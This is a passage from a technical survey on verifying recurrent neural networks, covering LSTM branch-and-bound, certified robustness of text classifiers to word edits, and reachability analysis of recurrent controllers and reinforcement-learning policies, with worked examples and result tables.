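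Refinement took longer than the linear bounds alone in every setting. In each branch, the verifier has to recompute the bounds for every step after the split, so refinement takes longer on longer sequences. Tanh networks were consistently slower to refine than ReLU networks because the verifier also has to fit new bounding lines to the tanh curves in each branch. Refinement is more practical as a second attempt than as a replacement for the linear bounds, because the extra time is then spent only on inputs that the linear bounds failed to certify.

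### LSTMs with up to seven steps

The LSTM tests are much smaller. They use handwritten digits from MNIST, at most 32 hidden units and at most seven steps. The table shows how many samples were recovered out of those on which the linear bounds failed.

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
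| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong describe how the number of recoveries rises up to two steps and then falls. In the wider networks, it rises because more samples fail and so enter refinement. The share recovered falls throughout. At 32 units, it drops from 88% at one step to 68%, then 36%, and then 16% at seven steps.

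Each additional step adds four gates, and their activations remain curved after a split, so one split removes a smaller share of the error than it would in a ReLU network. Since the recovery rate is already down to 16–30% at seven steps, it is risky to assume that the method works on LSTMs that read sequences as long as the pen strokes.

### Branch-and-bound for any nonlinear function

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed a broader version, GenBaB, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It can split any value that enters a nonlinear operation, including the multiplications in an LSTM. For example, the memory cell $c_t$ enters a tanh at the current step and a product with the forget gate at the next. Splitting its range tightens the bounds on both operations.

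GenBaB chooses a split by estimating each candidate's effect on the final bound. During the first verification attempt, it stores linear bounds that connect each candidate neuron directly to the network's inputs. For each possible split, it recomputes the lines only for the operations that the neuron feeds, then uses the stored bounds as a shortcut to estimate the resulting margin. Unlike an attribution score, this estimate accounts for how loose the lines are, so a neuron with a strong influence but nearly exact lines gets a poor rating.

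GenBaB chooses where to split from a table that it prepares once for each network. To make the table, it tries many combinations of ranges and splitting points and records the points that leave the smallest total gap between the bounding lines. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM, and GenBaB then reuses the table for every input.

After a split, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of later neurons, which saves time but loses some precision. In the two-unit example, the positive branch of $s_1$ would stay at −0.14 instead of improving to −0.08, and the verifier would have to rely on the next split. GenBaB does add each branch's condition to the bound calculation. In a branch where $z \ge 0$, it can subtract a non-negative multiple of $z$, chosen by an optimiser, from the lower bound. The bound remains sound inside the branch and rises for inputs outside it, so those inputs are less likely to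 determine the result.

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, with a 300-second limit for branch-and-bound on each input. The first is the seven-frame digit classifier from the PROVER experiments, again with ρ = 0.01. The other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs in four frames, and each colour value may change by up to 1/255. The CIFAR-10 tests exclude inputs that plain linear bounds already certified and inputs on which an attack succeeded, so those two rows contain only difficult cases.

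| LSTM | PROVER | GenBaB's bounds, no splitting | With splitting | Inputs an attack did not break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| Photographs, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Photographs, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

GenBaB certified more inputs than PROVER on all three networks, but most of the gain came before any splitting. On the digits, optimising the linear bounds added 19 images and splitting added two. On the photographs, splitting added four and five images. Shi and colleagues did not compare GenBaB with Cert-RNN or LinSyn because they had not obtained the code.

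Splitting helped far more on Shi and colleagues' vision transformers, which process the patches of an image together instead of one after another. On one of these networks, it raised the number of certified images from 1 to 49, out of 67 that an attack had not broken. The small gains on LSTMs are therefore not a general weakness of GenBaB. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting works poorly on some of their feedforward networks because the initial bounds are too loose. The same could be true of LSTMs, whose bounds loosen at every step, but the paper does not test this.

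The results for the seven-frame, 32-unit LSTMs cannot show which method splits neurons more effectively. GenBaB recovered two of the 16 digits that were still undecided (about 13%), and Lin and Hong recovered eight of 50 (16%). However, Lin and Hong started from POPQORN's weaker bounds and chose a radius just beyond what those bounds could certify, whereas GenBaB started from optimised bounds at a fixed radius. Lin and Hong also limited the Euclidean length of the change in each frame, while the GenBaB experiments limited the change in each pixel.

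A shared set of recurrent benchmarks would allow a direct comparison, but the main public contest has not provided one. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that includes GenBaB, won the contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. At least three entries can handle recurrent networks, according to their developers, but the organisers' overview of the benchmarks lists no recurrent network among the types tested.

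## Certifying text classifiers against word changes

An attacker can try to get a negative film review classified as positive by replacing "movie" with "film", deleting a "the" or repeating a word. A certified radius around each word's vector protects poorly against such edits. For example, deleting a word moves every later word to an earlier time step. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which certifies against the edits themselves. ARC uses plain intervals, which are less precise than linear bounds, but the network is trained so that intervals are precise enough to certify it.

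### One box per word

ARC builds on two papers from 2019 in which an attacker may replace words with others from a fixed list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) encloses the vectors of a word and all its permitted substitutes in the smallest box that contains them. If "movie" is (0.1, 0.6) and "film" is (0.3, 0.2), the first coordinate runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. The verifier passes these intervals through the LSTM. At a gate product, it multiplies the four pairs of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest results. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the certificate covers every combination of substitutions. The median review in IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, has $10^{31}$ combinations.

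These boxes let every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter shape when the attacker may change only δ words. Let $x$ be the vectors of the original sentence, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes made by substitutions at two different positions. Then

$$x + d_1 + d_2 = \tfrac12(x + 2d_1) + \tfrac12(x + 2d_2)$$

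A sentence with both substitutions is therefore the midpoint of two points, each with one substitution doubled. For any δ, the verifier can run the original sentence and each single substitution multiplied by δ through the first layer, then use intervals for the later layers. Huang and colleagues tested this only on convolutional networks, which read several neighbouring words together, and left recurrent networks to future work.

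### Writing the attacker's options as rules

An ARC rule specifies which words it matches, what may replace them and how often it may apply. The rule language comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Most of the ARC experiments combine two of three rules: delete a stop word such as "the" or "of", duplicate a word, or replace a word with a synonym. Every edit applies to the original text and edits cannot overlap, so an attacker cannot chain synonyms to reach a word far in meaning from the original.

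Suppose a 20-word sentence has six stop words, and eight of its other words have four synonyms each. The attacker may replace up to two words and delete up to one stop word. The number of edited versions, including the original, is

$$\left(1 + 8\cdot 4 + \binom{8}{2}\cdot 4^2\right)(1 + 6) = 481 \times 7 = 3{,}367$$

With no limit on either rule, there would be $5^8 \times 2^6$, or 25 million, versions. Running an LSTM separately on each of the 3,367 versions within the limits takes 64,454 steps. That is practical for one sentence, but training would require repeating it for every sentence on every pass through the data.

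Like the neighbourhood automata used with PDV, the rules describe a large set of texts compactly. But ARC bounds the network's output over the whole set instead of sampling from it.

### Sharing hidden states

Many edited sentences begin with the same words, and the LSTM's state after a shared beginning is the same. ARC computes that state once. Write $H_j^{d,s}$ for the set of states the LSTM can be in after the first $j$ original words, with exactly $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions so far. A state can enter this set in three ways:

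1. The LSTM reads word $j$ unchanged, starting from a state in $H_{j-1}^{d,s}$.
2. It reads a synonym of word $j$, starting from a state in $H_{j-1}^{d,s-1}$.
3. The attacker deletes word $j$, and a state in $H_{j-1}^{d-1,s}$ carries over as it is.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the phrase "to the movie". The attacker may delete either "to" or "the", and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". We can simplify the arithmetic by replacing the LSTM with a single unit, $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, that starts at zero. We will use inputs of 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 1.1 for "film" and 0.9 for "movies".

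| Original words covered | Deletions | Substitutions | Edited text so far | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0 | 0 | to | 0.2 |
| to | 1 | 0 | (nothing) | 0 |
| to the | 0 | 0 | to the | 0.5 |
| to the | 1 | 0 | the / to | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| to the movie | 0 | 0 | to the movie | 1.25 |
| to the movie | 1 | 0 | the movie / to movie | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| to the movie | 0 | 1 | to the film / to the movies | 1.15 to 1.35 |
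| to the movie | 1 | 1 | the film / the movies / to film / to movies | 1.0 to 1.3 |

After two words and one deletion, the text so far is either "the", with state 0.4, or "to", with state 0.2. ARC merges the two states into the interval $[0.2, 0.4]$ and processes it once. In the last row, a single calculation, $0.5 \times [0.2, 0.4] + [0.9, 1.1]$, covers four sentences. The final state is at least 1.0 for all nine sentences, so if the classifier outputs "positive" whenever the state exceeds 0.95, ARC has certified them all. This takes seven interval steps, while running each sentence separately would take 21 ordinary steps.

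The merging matters more than the sharing, because without it the sets of states would keep growing. In the 20-word example, ARC tracks at most six combinations of deletions and substitutions at each position and needs at most 152 interval steps, each taking about as much computation as two ordinary steps. The work grows in proportion to sentence length, but each additional rule multiplies the number of combinations. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a rule set for film reviews, with edits such as replacing "this is" with "it's" or repeating an exclamation mark. It has four rules that can each be used once and allows up to two synonym substitutions, which gives $2^4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations.

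The intervals in the table are exact because the network has only one unit. With more units, a merged box also contains states that no edited sentence produces, and the boxes widen at each step, as in the rotation example. ARC is therefore sound but incomplete.

### Training against the bounds

This looseness is severe on normally trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. ARC certified 4.6% of the test sentences against two deletions and two synonym substitutions, although running every edited version showed that 68.9% were robust.

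The verifiers in earlier sections respond to loose bounds by computing better ones for the same network. Certified training changes the network instead. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{loss on the original text} + \kappa\,\text{upper bound on the loss over all edits}$$

where κ is a weight, set to 0.8 for IMDB. The upper bound comes from the intervals, so gradient descent can reduce it by making the network less sensitive to edits or by choosing weights that make the intervals widen less. Training this way takes two to four times as long per pass through the data as normal training.

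The training program must widen the boxes gradually, from zero to full size. When Jia and colleagues used full-size boxes from the start, the LSTM's certified accuracy on development data fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. They also train a layer that transforms the word vectors before the program draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without this arrangement, a convolutional network's certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%. ARC trains in much the same way but computes the upper bound from its merged states.

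An LSTM could narrow its intervals by forgetting early words, which would defeat the purpose of a recurrent network. Jia and colleagues checked for this with an artificial task in which the LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace all the words in between with anything. After certified training, the LSTM was certifiably correct on all 1,000 test sequences. The experiment shows that certified training can preserve memory, but it doesn't show this for texts as long as a film review, because the training sequences had only three to ten words.

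### Clean, attacked, exhaustive and certified accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report four accuracies, each as a share of all test sentences. Clean accuracy uses the original text. Attacked accuracy requires correct answers on the original and on five edited versions chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to pick edits likely to cause errors. Exhaustive accuracy requires correct answers on every permitted version, and certified accuracy requires a proof from ARC that all those answers are correct. The table shows results for the LSTMs trained on SST2, with each rule allowed up to twice.

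| Rules | Training | Clean | Attacked | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, synonym | Normal | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Delete, synonym | HotFlip | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| Delete, synonym | ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Duplicate, synonym | Normal | 84.6% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Duplicate, synonym | HotFlip | 82.5% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Duplicate, synonym | ARC | 80.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
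| Delete, duplicate | Normal | 84.6% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| Delete, duplicate | HotFlip | 84.4% | 80.6% | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Delete, duplicate | ARC | 82.6% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

ARC training lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 to 4.4 percentage points. It raises exhaustive accuracy by 8 to 9 points over normal training and by 2 to 6 points over training on HotFlip's edits. Certified accuracy improves by far the most, so certified training mainly produces networks whose robustness is easy to prove.

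Accuracy against the HotFlip attack ranks the networks wrongly in all three groups. Networks trained on HotFlip's edits do best against HotFlip, but ARC's networks do best when every version is tested. Huang and colleagues found a much larger gap between attack and exhaustive accuracy when they allowed up to three keyboard typos per sentence. A convolutional network trained on HotFlip's typos scored 74.9% against the attack and 25.8% in the exhaustive test. Certified training gave 73.1% on both but lowered clean accuracy from 79.8% to 74.2%.

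ARC did less well on Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along the branches of a parsed sentence. On a five-class version of the dataset, certified accuracy was 17% to 31%, while exhaustive accuracy was 38% to 42%.

IMDB reviews are long, and Jia and colleagues allowed every word in them to change. An attack that evolves a population of edited reviews reduced a normally trained LSTM to 6.9% accuracy. Certified training raised accuracy under this attack to 64.7%. Certified accuracy was 63.0%, so the bounds had become nearly tight. A model that averages the word vectors reached 68.9% certified accuracy, and a convolutional network reached 74.2%. Jia and colleagues suggest that looseness builds up along an LSTM's long chain of computation. Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

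Limiting the number of changes makes the task easier. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text in both directions, when the attacker may replace up to two words in an IMDB review:

| Training | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' method | 76.8% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| ARC | 86.3% | 78.2% | 71.0% |

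The comparison favours ARC, because the other two methods train for any number of substitutions. ASCC, by Xinshuai Dong and colleagues, uses gradient search to find difficult mixtures of synonyms and trains on them, without computing a sound bound. Its network is the most robust of the three in the exhaustive test, but ARC cannot certify it on any review.

### Larger edit budgets and other certificates

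When so few changes are allowed, exhaustive testing gives a better answer than ARC, so ARC's bounds are most useful during training and when more changes are allowed. Zhang and colleagues tested an LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonym substitutions, raising both limits from one to five. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, and at limits of five the largest set contained about $10^{10}$ sentences. ARC checked the whole test set in 3.6 minutes on average. Between limits of one and three, exhaustive accuracy fell by 5.4 points and certified accuracy by 14.2, so most of the decline in certified accuracy over that range came from looser bounds.

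A comparison of ARC with POPQORN allowed up to three synonyms in each of 100 sentences. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes. On an ARC-trained network, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, though POPQORN crashed on another 45%. On a normally trained network, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC only 5%, even though POPQORN had to cover a whole ball of vectors around each word instead of just the synonyms. POPQORN's linear bounds are thus still the better choice for a network not trained for certification.

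Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer, which avoids having to bound the network's internal computation. SAFER, by Mao Ye and colleagues, applies this approach to synonyms. It certified 86.7% of IMDB reviews against two substitutions, compared with 79.6% for ARC on the same network. SAFER's certificate applies to the majority vote, not a single run of the LSTM, and has a 1% risk of error because SAFER estimates the vote from a sample.

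### What the synonym list leaves out

A certificate covers exactly the edits its rules allow. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. They then use a separate language model to remove substitutes that make the text much less probable. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 have no neighbours, so the certificate treats them as fixed, even if a writer could easily replace them.

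The substitution lists also contain words that change a sentence's meaning. When Jia and colleagues attacked a normally trained network, the permitted substitutions turned "worst" into "toughest", "incredible" into "unthinkable" and "wait till" into "wait unless". A robust network must give the same answer before and after such changes, so certification can penalise a network for responding to a real difference in meaning. This may explain part of the lost accuracy. The certifiably trained convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training data, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the permitted edits may add a lot of noise.

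Giving all the words in each group of synonyms the same vector would automatically make a network robust to synonym substitutions, but the groups become far too large. Following chains of neighbours puts 19,122 words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

ARC's rules can include phrases, but someone has to think of each rule. A certificate for synonyms, deletions and duplications doesn't cover rewriting "I hated it" as "I couldn't sit through it". The exhaustive test has the same limit, because it tries only the versions the rules generate.

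### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates for recurrent text models bound how fast the output can change. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) compute a growth bound matrix $M$ for an LSTM step, where $M_{ij}$ bounds the absolute value of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ over the whole input domain. If each input $j$ changes by $\delta_j$, output $i$ changes by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. During training, they add the entries of $M$ to the loss as a penalty. Covering a whole sentence requires chaining the bounds across steps, because changing a word also changes the state that later steps receive.

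Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Their penalty does not need a list, but their definition of certified robustness still uses one, consisting of each word's nearest neighbours. They also overstate ARC's limits when they describe it as restricted to two substitutions. ARC certified 73.3% of SST2 sentences against up to three synonym substitutions, close to the 77.9% found by exhaustive checking.

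Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound $T$ on the second derivatives, which measure curvature, and penalise that too. Their inequality limits the change in output $i$ to

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac12\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

For a given network, this bound can never be tighter than the 2025 bound, which is its first term alone. For example, suppose the input to tanh is 2 and can change by up to 0.1. The first derivative of tanh is at most 1 and the second at most 0.77, so the 2025 bound is 0.1 and the new one is about 0.104. The true change in output is below 0.008. Including curvature would tighten the bound to 0.011 if the first term used the actual derivative at 2, which is about 0.07. Any improvement from the published inequality must therefore come from training networks with smaller derivatives.

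The reported improvements are large. Bouri and Saoud report certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, about 23 points above the 2025 method. Both papers also cover convolutional networks, and neither names the architecture when introducing its figure, so the figures are not directly comparable with ARC's results for LSTMs.

Other recent work has moved away from recurrent networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose for deep models such as BERT. Randomized smoothing works with any architecture. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by masking randomly chosen words and replacing them with similar ones. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies sequence classifiers against insertions, deletions and substitutions by randomly deleting parts of the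 input, at a rate that can depend on the input's length. Both methods could be applied to an LSTM, but the certificate would again cover the vote over many altered copies of the input.

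## Verifying recurrent controllers and agents over time

A controller's output affects its next input, unlike a text classifier's. If the controller steers a cart too far left, its next reading comes from that position. The verifier therefore has to model the network and its environment together and show that the combined system stays in a safe region at every step, which a certified radius for a single action does not establish. RNSVerify and its successors encode the whole run for an exact solver. Reachability methods instead carry forward a description of every state the system could be in.

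### A cart and two recurrent units

Suppose a cart starts at a position $p_1$ between −1 and 1. Its controller has two recurrent units, one for each side of the centre, and both start at zero:

$$r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_t + 0.25\,r_{t-1}), \qquad l_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-p_t + 0.25\,l_{t-1})$$
$$p_{t+1} = p_t - 0.8\,r_t + 0.8\,l_t$$

The property to verify is that the cart is within 0.5 of the centre at steps 2 and 3. From $p_1 = 1$, the controller moves it to 0.2 and then to −0.16, so this run is safe.

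Plain intervals cannot prove the property for all starting positions. With them, $r_1$ and $l_1$ can take any values from 0 to 1, so the bounds are −1.8 to 1.8 for $p_2$ and −3.44 to 3.44 for $p_3$. These ranges include cases where the controller pushes a cart on the far right further right, which never happens. This kind of error widens both the later hidden states and the next input, whereas in a classifier it widens only the later hidden states.

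### Star sets

A star set keeps track of how the quantities depend on each other. It contains all points of the form

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

where $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are basis vectors, and the linear inequalities limit the variables $\alpha_i$. An affine map $Wx + b$ changes the centre to $Wc + b$ and each basis vector to $Wv_i$. The inequalities stay the same, so this step is exact. ReLU is harder, as the cart example shows:

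1. The starting star has centre 0, basis vector 1 and $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, so $p_1 = \alpha$. The two units receive $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$.
2. The input to $r_1$ crosses zero, so the verifier splits the star. One copy gains the constraint $\alpha \ge 0$ and has $r_1 = \alpha$. The other gains $\alpha < 0$ and has $r_1 = 0$.
3. In the first copy, the input to $l_1$ is never positive, so $l_1 = 0$ without another split. In the second copy, $l_1 = -\alpha$.
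4. Both copies now give $p_2 = 0.2\alpha$. In the first, the units receive $0.45\alpha$ and $-0.2\alpha$ at the second step, and neither crosses zero. This gives $p_3 = 0.2\alpha - 0.8 \cdot 0.45\alpha = -0.16\alpha$. The second copy gives the same formula.

Two stars describe the result exactly, although four ReLUs could have produced up to 16.

The approximate method keeps a single star instead of splitting it. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the method adds a new variable β for the output. It requires β to be at least 0, at least $z$ and no higher than CROWN's upper line. These three constraints enclose the ReLU in a triangle. A star can keep both lower bounds, while CROWN has to choose a single lower line. The star gains one variable and three constraints for each ReLU whose input range crosses zero.

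| Method | Position at step 2 | Position at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.8 to 1.8 | −3.44 to 3.44 |
| One approximate star | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Exact stars | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.16 to 0.16 |

Either kind of star proves that the cart is safe.

### Stars on the speaker-recognition networks

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applies both methods to recurrent networks with ReLU. It builds on an existing verifier, which *NNV* (2020) describes for feedforward networks, including those that control a linear or nonlinear plant (the controlled machine or process). The experiments reuse the speaker-recognition networks of Jacoby and colleagues, with ρ = 0.01, and have no feedback from a plant, so they measure how well stars handle recurrence but not closed loops.

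With $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, the exact method can produce up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps. The actual number depended heavily on the input. On a small network with one recurrent layer, ten of the 25 inputs needed only one star after 20 steps. Another input needed 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, growing about 1.6 times per step. That input took 378 seconds, three-fifths of the total time for all 25. The average was about 25 seconds per input, roughly a tenth of RNSVerify's.

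The exact method also found that the small network is not robust for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps, although Jacoby and colleagues reported that RnnVerify and RNSVerify had both proved every query on it. The two papers checked different properties, which may explain some of the conflict. Jacoby and colleagues compared the top speaker's score only with the runner-up's, while Tran and colleagues require it to exceed every other speaker's. But Tran and colleagues also report that RnnVerify still certified all 25 inputs as robust at ρ = 1, a hundred times the original radius, which suggests a fault in the tool or in how they ran it. Running one of the violating sequences through the network and publishing the scores would settle whether the violations are real. Until someone resolves the conflict, RnnVerify's proofs on the larger speaker networks also need independent confirmation.

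On those larger networks, Tran and colleagues used the approximate method, which solves two linear programs to find a neuron's exact range within a star. A "fully relaxed" version instead estimates the range from the limits on each variable, which is faster but looser. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, with the average time.

| Recurrent units | RnnVerify | Approximate star | Fully relaxed star |
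|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25, 5.0 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| 2 + 2 | 25, 8.3 s | 9, 92 s | 6, 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12, 151 s | 25, 0.13 s | 24, 0.05 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15, 14 s | 18, 14 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8, 2.6 s | 21, 509 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2, 14 s | 17, 11 s | 9, 0.07 s |

Star-set verification does best on the network with one recurrent layer of eight units, where RnnVerify's invariants were weakest. A second recurrent layer makes it much slower because more ReLUs have input ranges that include both negative and positive values, and each of these ReLUs makes the linear programs larger.

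On the four larger networks, over all lengths, the approximate star produces 72% more proofs than RnnVerify, rather than the 35% more that Tran and colleagues claim. They credit RnnVerify with 1,241 proofs, but the rows of their table add up to 968, close to the 969 that Jacoby and colleagues reported. The approximate star's rows add up to 1,666 out of 1,900.

Exact stars remain limited to small problems, and *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes them as often infeasible for very large networks. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets to LSTMs. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, adds quantitative verification, which concerns how probable a violation is.

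### Closing the loop with hybrid zonotopes

At each step, Tran and colleagues pair every member of the hidden-state set with every member of the input set. This is correct when an attacker chooses each input separately. In a closed loop, this method includes impossible pairings, because the hidden state and the next input both depend on the same past. In the cart example, a large $r_1$ goes with a large $p_2$. Treating the two as independent widens the range of $p_3$ from ±0.16 to ±0.2, even with exact splitting.

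*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) preserves this connection by storing pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to at step $t$. It represents the set of pairs as a hybrid zonotope. Like a star, a hybrid zonotope has a centre and basis vectors, but some of its variables can only be −1 or 1. Each binary variable records whether one ReLU's input is positive or negative. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent a union of many pieces without listing them.

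The representation grows linearly with the number of ReLUs whose inputs cross zero. If there are $N_t$ of them by step $t$, it gains $N_t$ binary variables, $4N_t$ continuous variables and $3N_t$ equations. With exact stars, the number of pieces can double with every such ReLU. But checking whether the set intersects the unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver may need to try a large share of the $2^{N_t}$ combinations.

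Zhang and Xu limit the computation by choosing how many ReLUs to represent exactly. Across all layers and time steps, they rank the ReLUs whose input range $[l, u]$ crosses zero by the area of the triangle that would replace each one, $|l|u/2$. Those with the largest areas keep their binary variables, and triangles replace the rest. Raising the number of exact ReLUs can only shrink the computed set, which becomes exact once this number reaches $N_t$. Tran and colleagues also rank neurons to decide which ranges to compute precisely, but their published score, $u(u-l)/2$, is not the triangle's area. A ReLU with an input range from −0.001 to 3 would score 4.5, although its triangle has an area of 0.0015.

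Storing pairs also lets the verifier work backwards. It finds where the system can go by restricting the first state in each pair to the starting region and reading off the second. It finds which starting points lead to unsafe states by restricting the second state to the unsafe region and reading off the first. In the cart example, every pair satisfies $p_3 = -0.16\,p_1$. If positions below −0.12 were unsafe at step 3, the backward set would contain every starting position above 0.75. An engineer could then rule out those positions, whereas a forward check would only show that some starting position is unsafe. Forward analysis usually takes less computation when the aim is only to prove safety, because it begins with a small starting region instead of all possible states.

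In a small experiment, Zhang and Xu simulated two carts connected by springs and dampers, using a network of four recurrent units to model the carts' motion and one of eight as the controller. They computed the reachable positions and velocities up to step 5, 0.4 seconds after the start. By then, nine ReLUs had input ranges that crossed zero. Representing all nine exactly gave the exact reachable sets, while representing at most two exactly gave larger sets that contained them. They also defined a small unsafe region and computed the starting states that reach it at step 5. They report no running times or comparisons with other tools. Hosseini and colleagues had already verified a closed loop with two recurrent layers of 32 units over ten steps, but only in the forward direction.

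The results also concern a learned model of the carts. Zhang and Xu trained a network to approximate the equations of motion and do not bound the approximation error, so a proof does not carry over to the carts themselves, as with RNSVerify's pendulum. The equations in this example are linear, so the verifier could have passed sets through them exactly.

### Which memories can an agent have?

Zhang and Xu assume that the controller's hidden state starts at zero. An agent that has been running for a while can reach the same situation through many histories, each leaving a different hidden state. RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini's method for policies trained by reinforcement learning, estimates how many of these hidden states would make the agent choose an undesired action.

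The property covers one situation at a time, with a fixed observation $o$ and an undesired action. For a navigation agent next to an obstacle, the undesired action is moving into the obstacle. An extra output layer computes a number $f(h, o)$ that is positive when the agent, with hidden state $h$, avoids this action. The quantity of interest is the share of feasible hidden states with $f(h, o) \le 0$.

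There is no known formula for which hidden states are feasible, so RNN-ProVe trains a classifier to recognise them, using pairs of environment states and hidden states recorded during training. For verification, the method draws hidden states uniformly from the whole space, keeps those the classifier labels feasible in the chosen situation, and runs the policy on each.

PDV's guarantee applies only when it finds no violation. RNN-ProVe's takes the form of an estimate with an error margin:

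$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p^*| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \gamma, \qquad \varepsilon = \hat e + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated share and $p^*$ is the true share. The margin is the sum of the classifier's error rate $\hat e$ on held-out data, an allowance $\varepsilon_c$ for measuring that rate on a finite sample, and the sampling error $\varepsilon_s$ in the final estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample sizes for the last two terms, as it did for the basic statistical check. If the margin is 5% and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ can each be 2%. At 99.9% confidence, splitting γ equally between them requires 10,368 held-out examples and the same number of accepted hidden states.

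This argument has a gap. The theorem defines $p^*$ as a share of all hidden states, feasible or not, while the program divides the number of violations by the number of states it accepts. The difference matters when few states are feasible. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sampled states are feasible and none of them causes a violation. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the sample could accept ten infeasible states that cause violations. The program would then report violations in 10 out of 110 states, or about 9%.

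### Grid worlds and a shared box

In the single-agent task, an agent crosses a grid in which about a fifth of the cells contain obstacles, and it observes only the cells next to it. In the two-agent task, the agents must push a large box together. Each agent observes only the cell in front of it, and both should push when they are at the box. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten GRU-based policies for each task. The table gives their estimates from a million samples, at 99% confidence.

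| Task | GRU units | Violations | Error margin | Violations without the classifier | Adapted linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00% | 23.87% | 1.43%, 216 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 21.24% | 13.01%, 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61% | 4.94% | none in 45 minutes |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76% | – | – |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12% | – | – |

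Leaving out the classifier greatly inflates the violation rate, which supports Marzari and Marchesini's objection to bounding the hidden states with boxes. Most violations in the smallest grid involved hidden states that the policy could not have reached.

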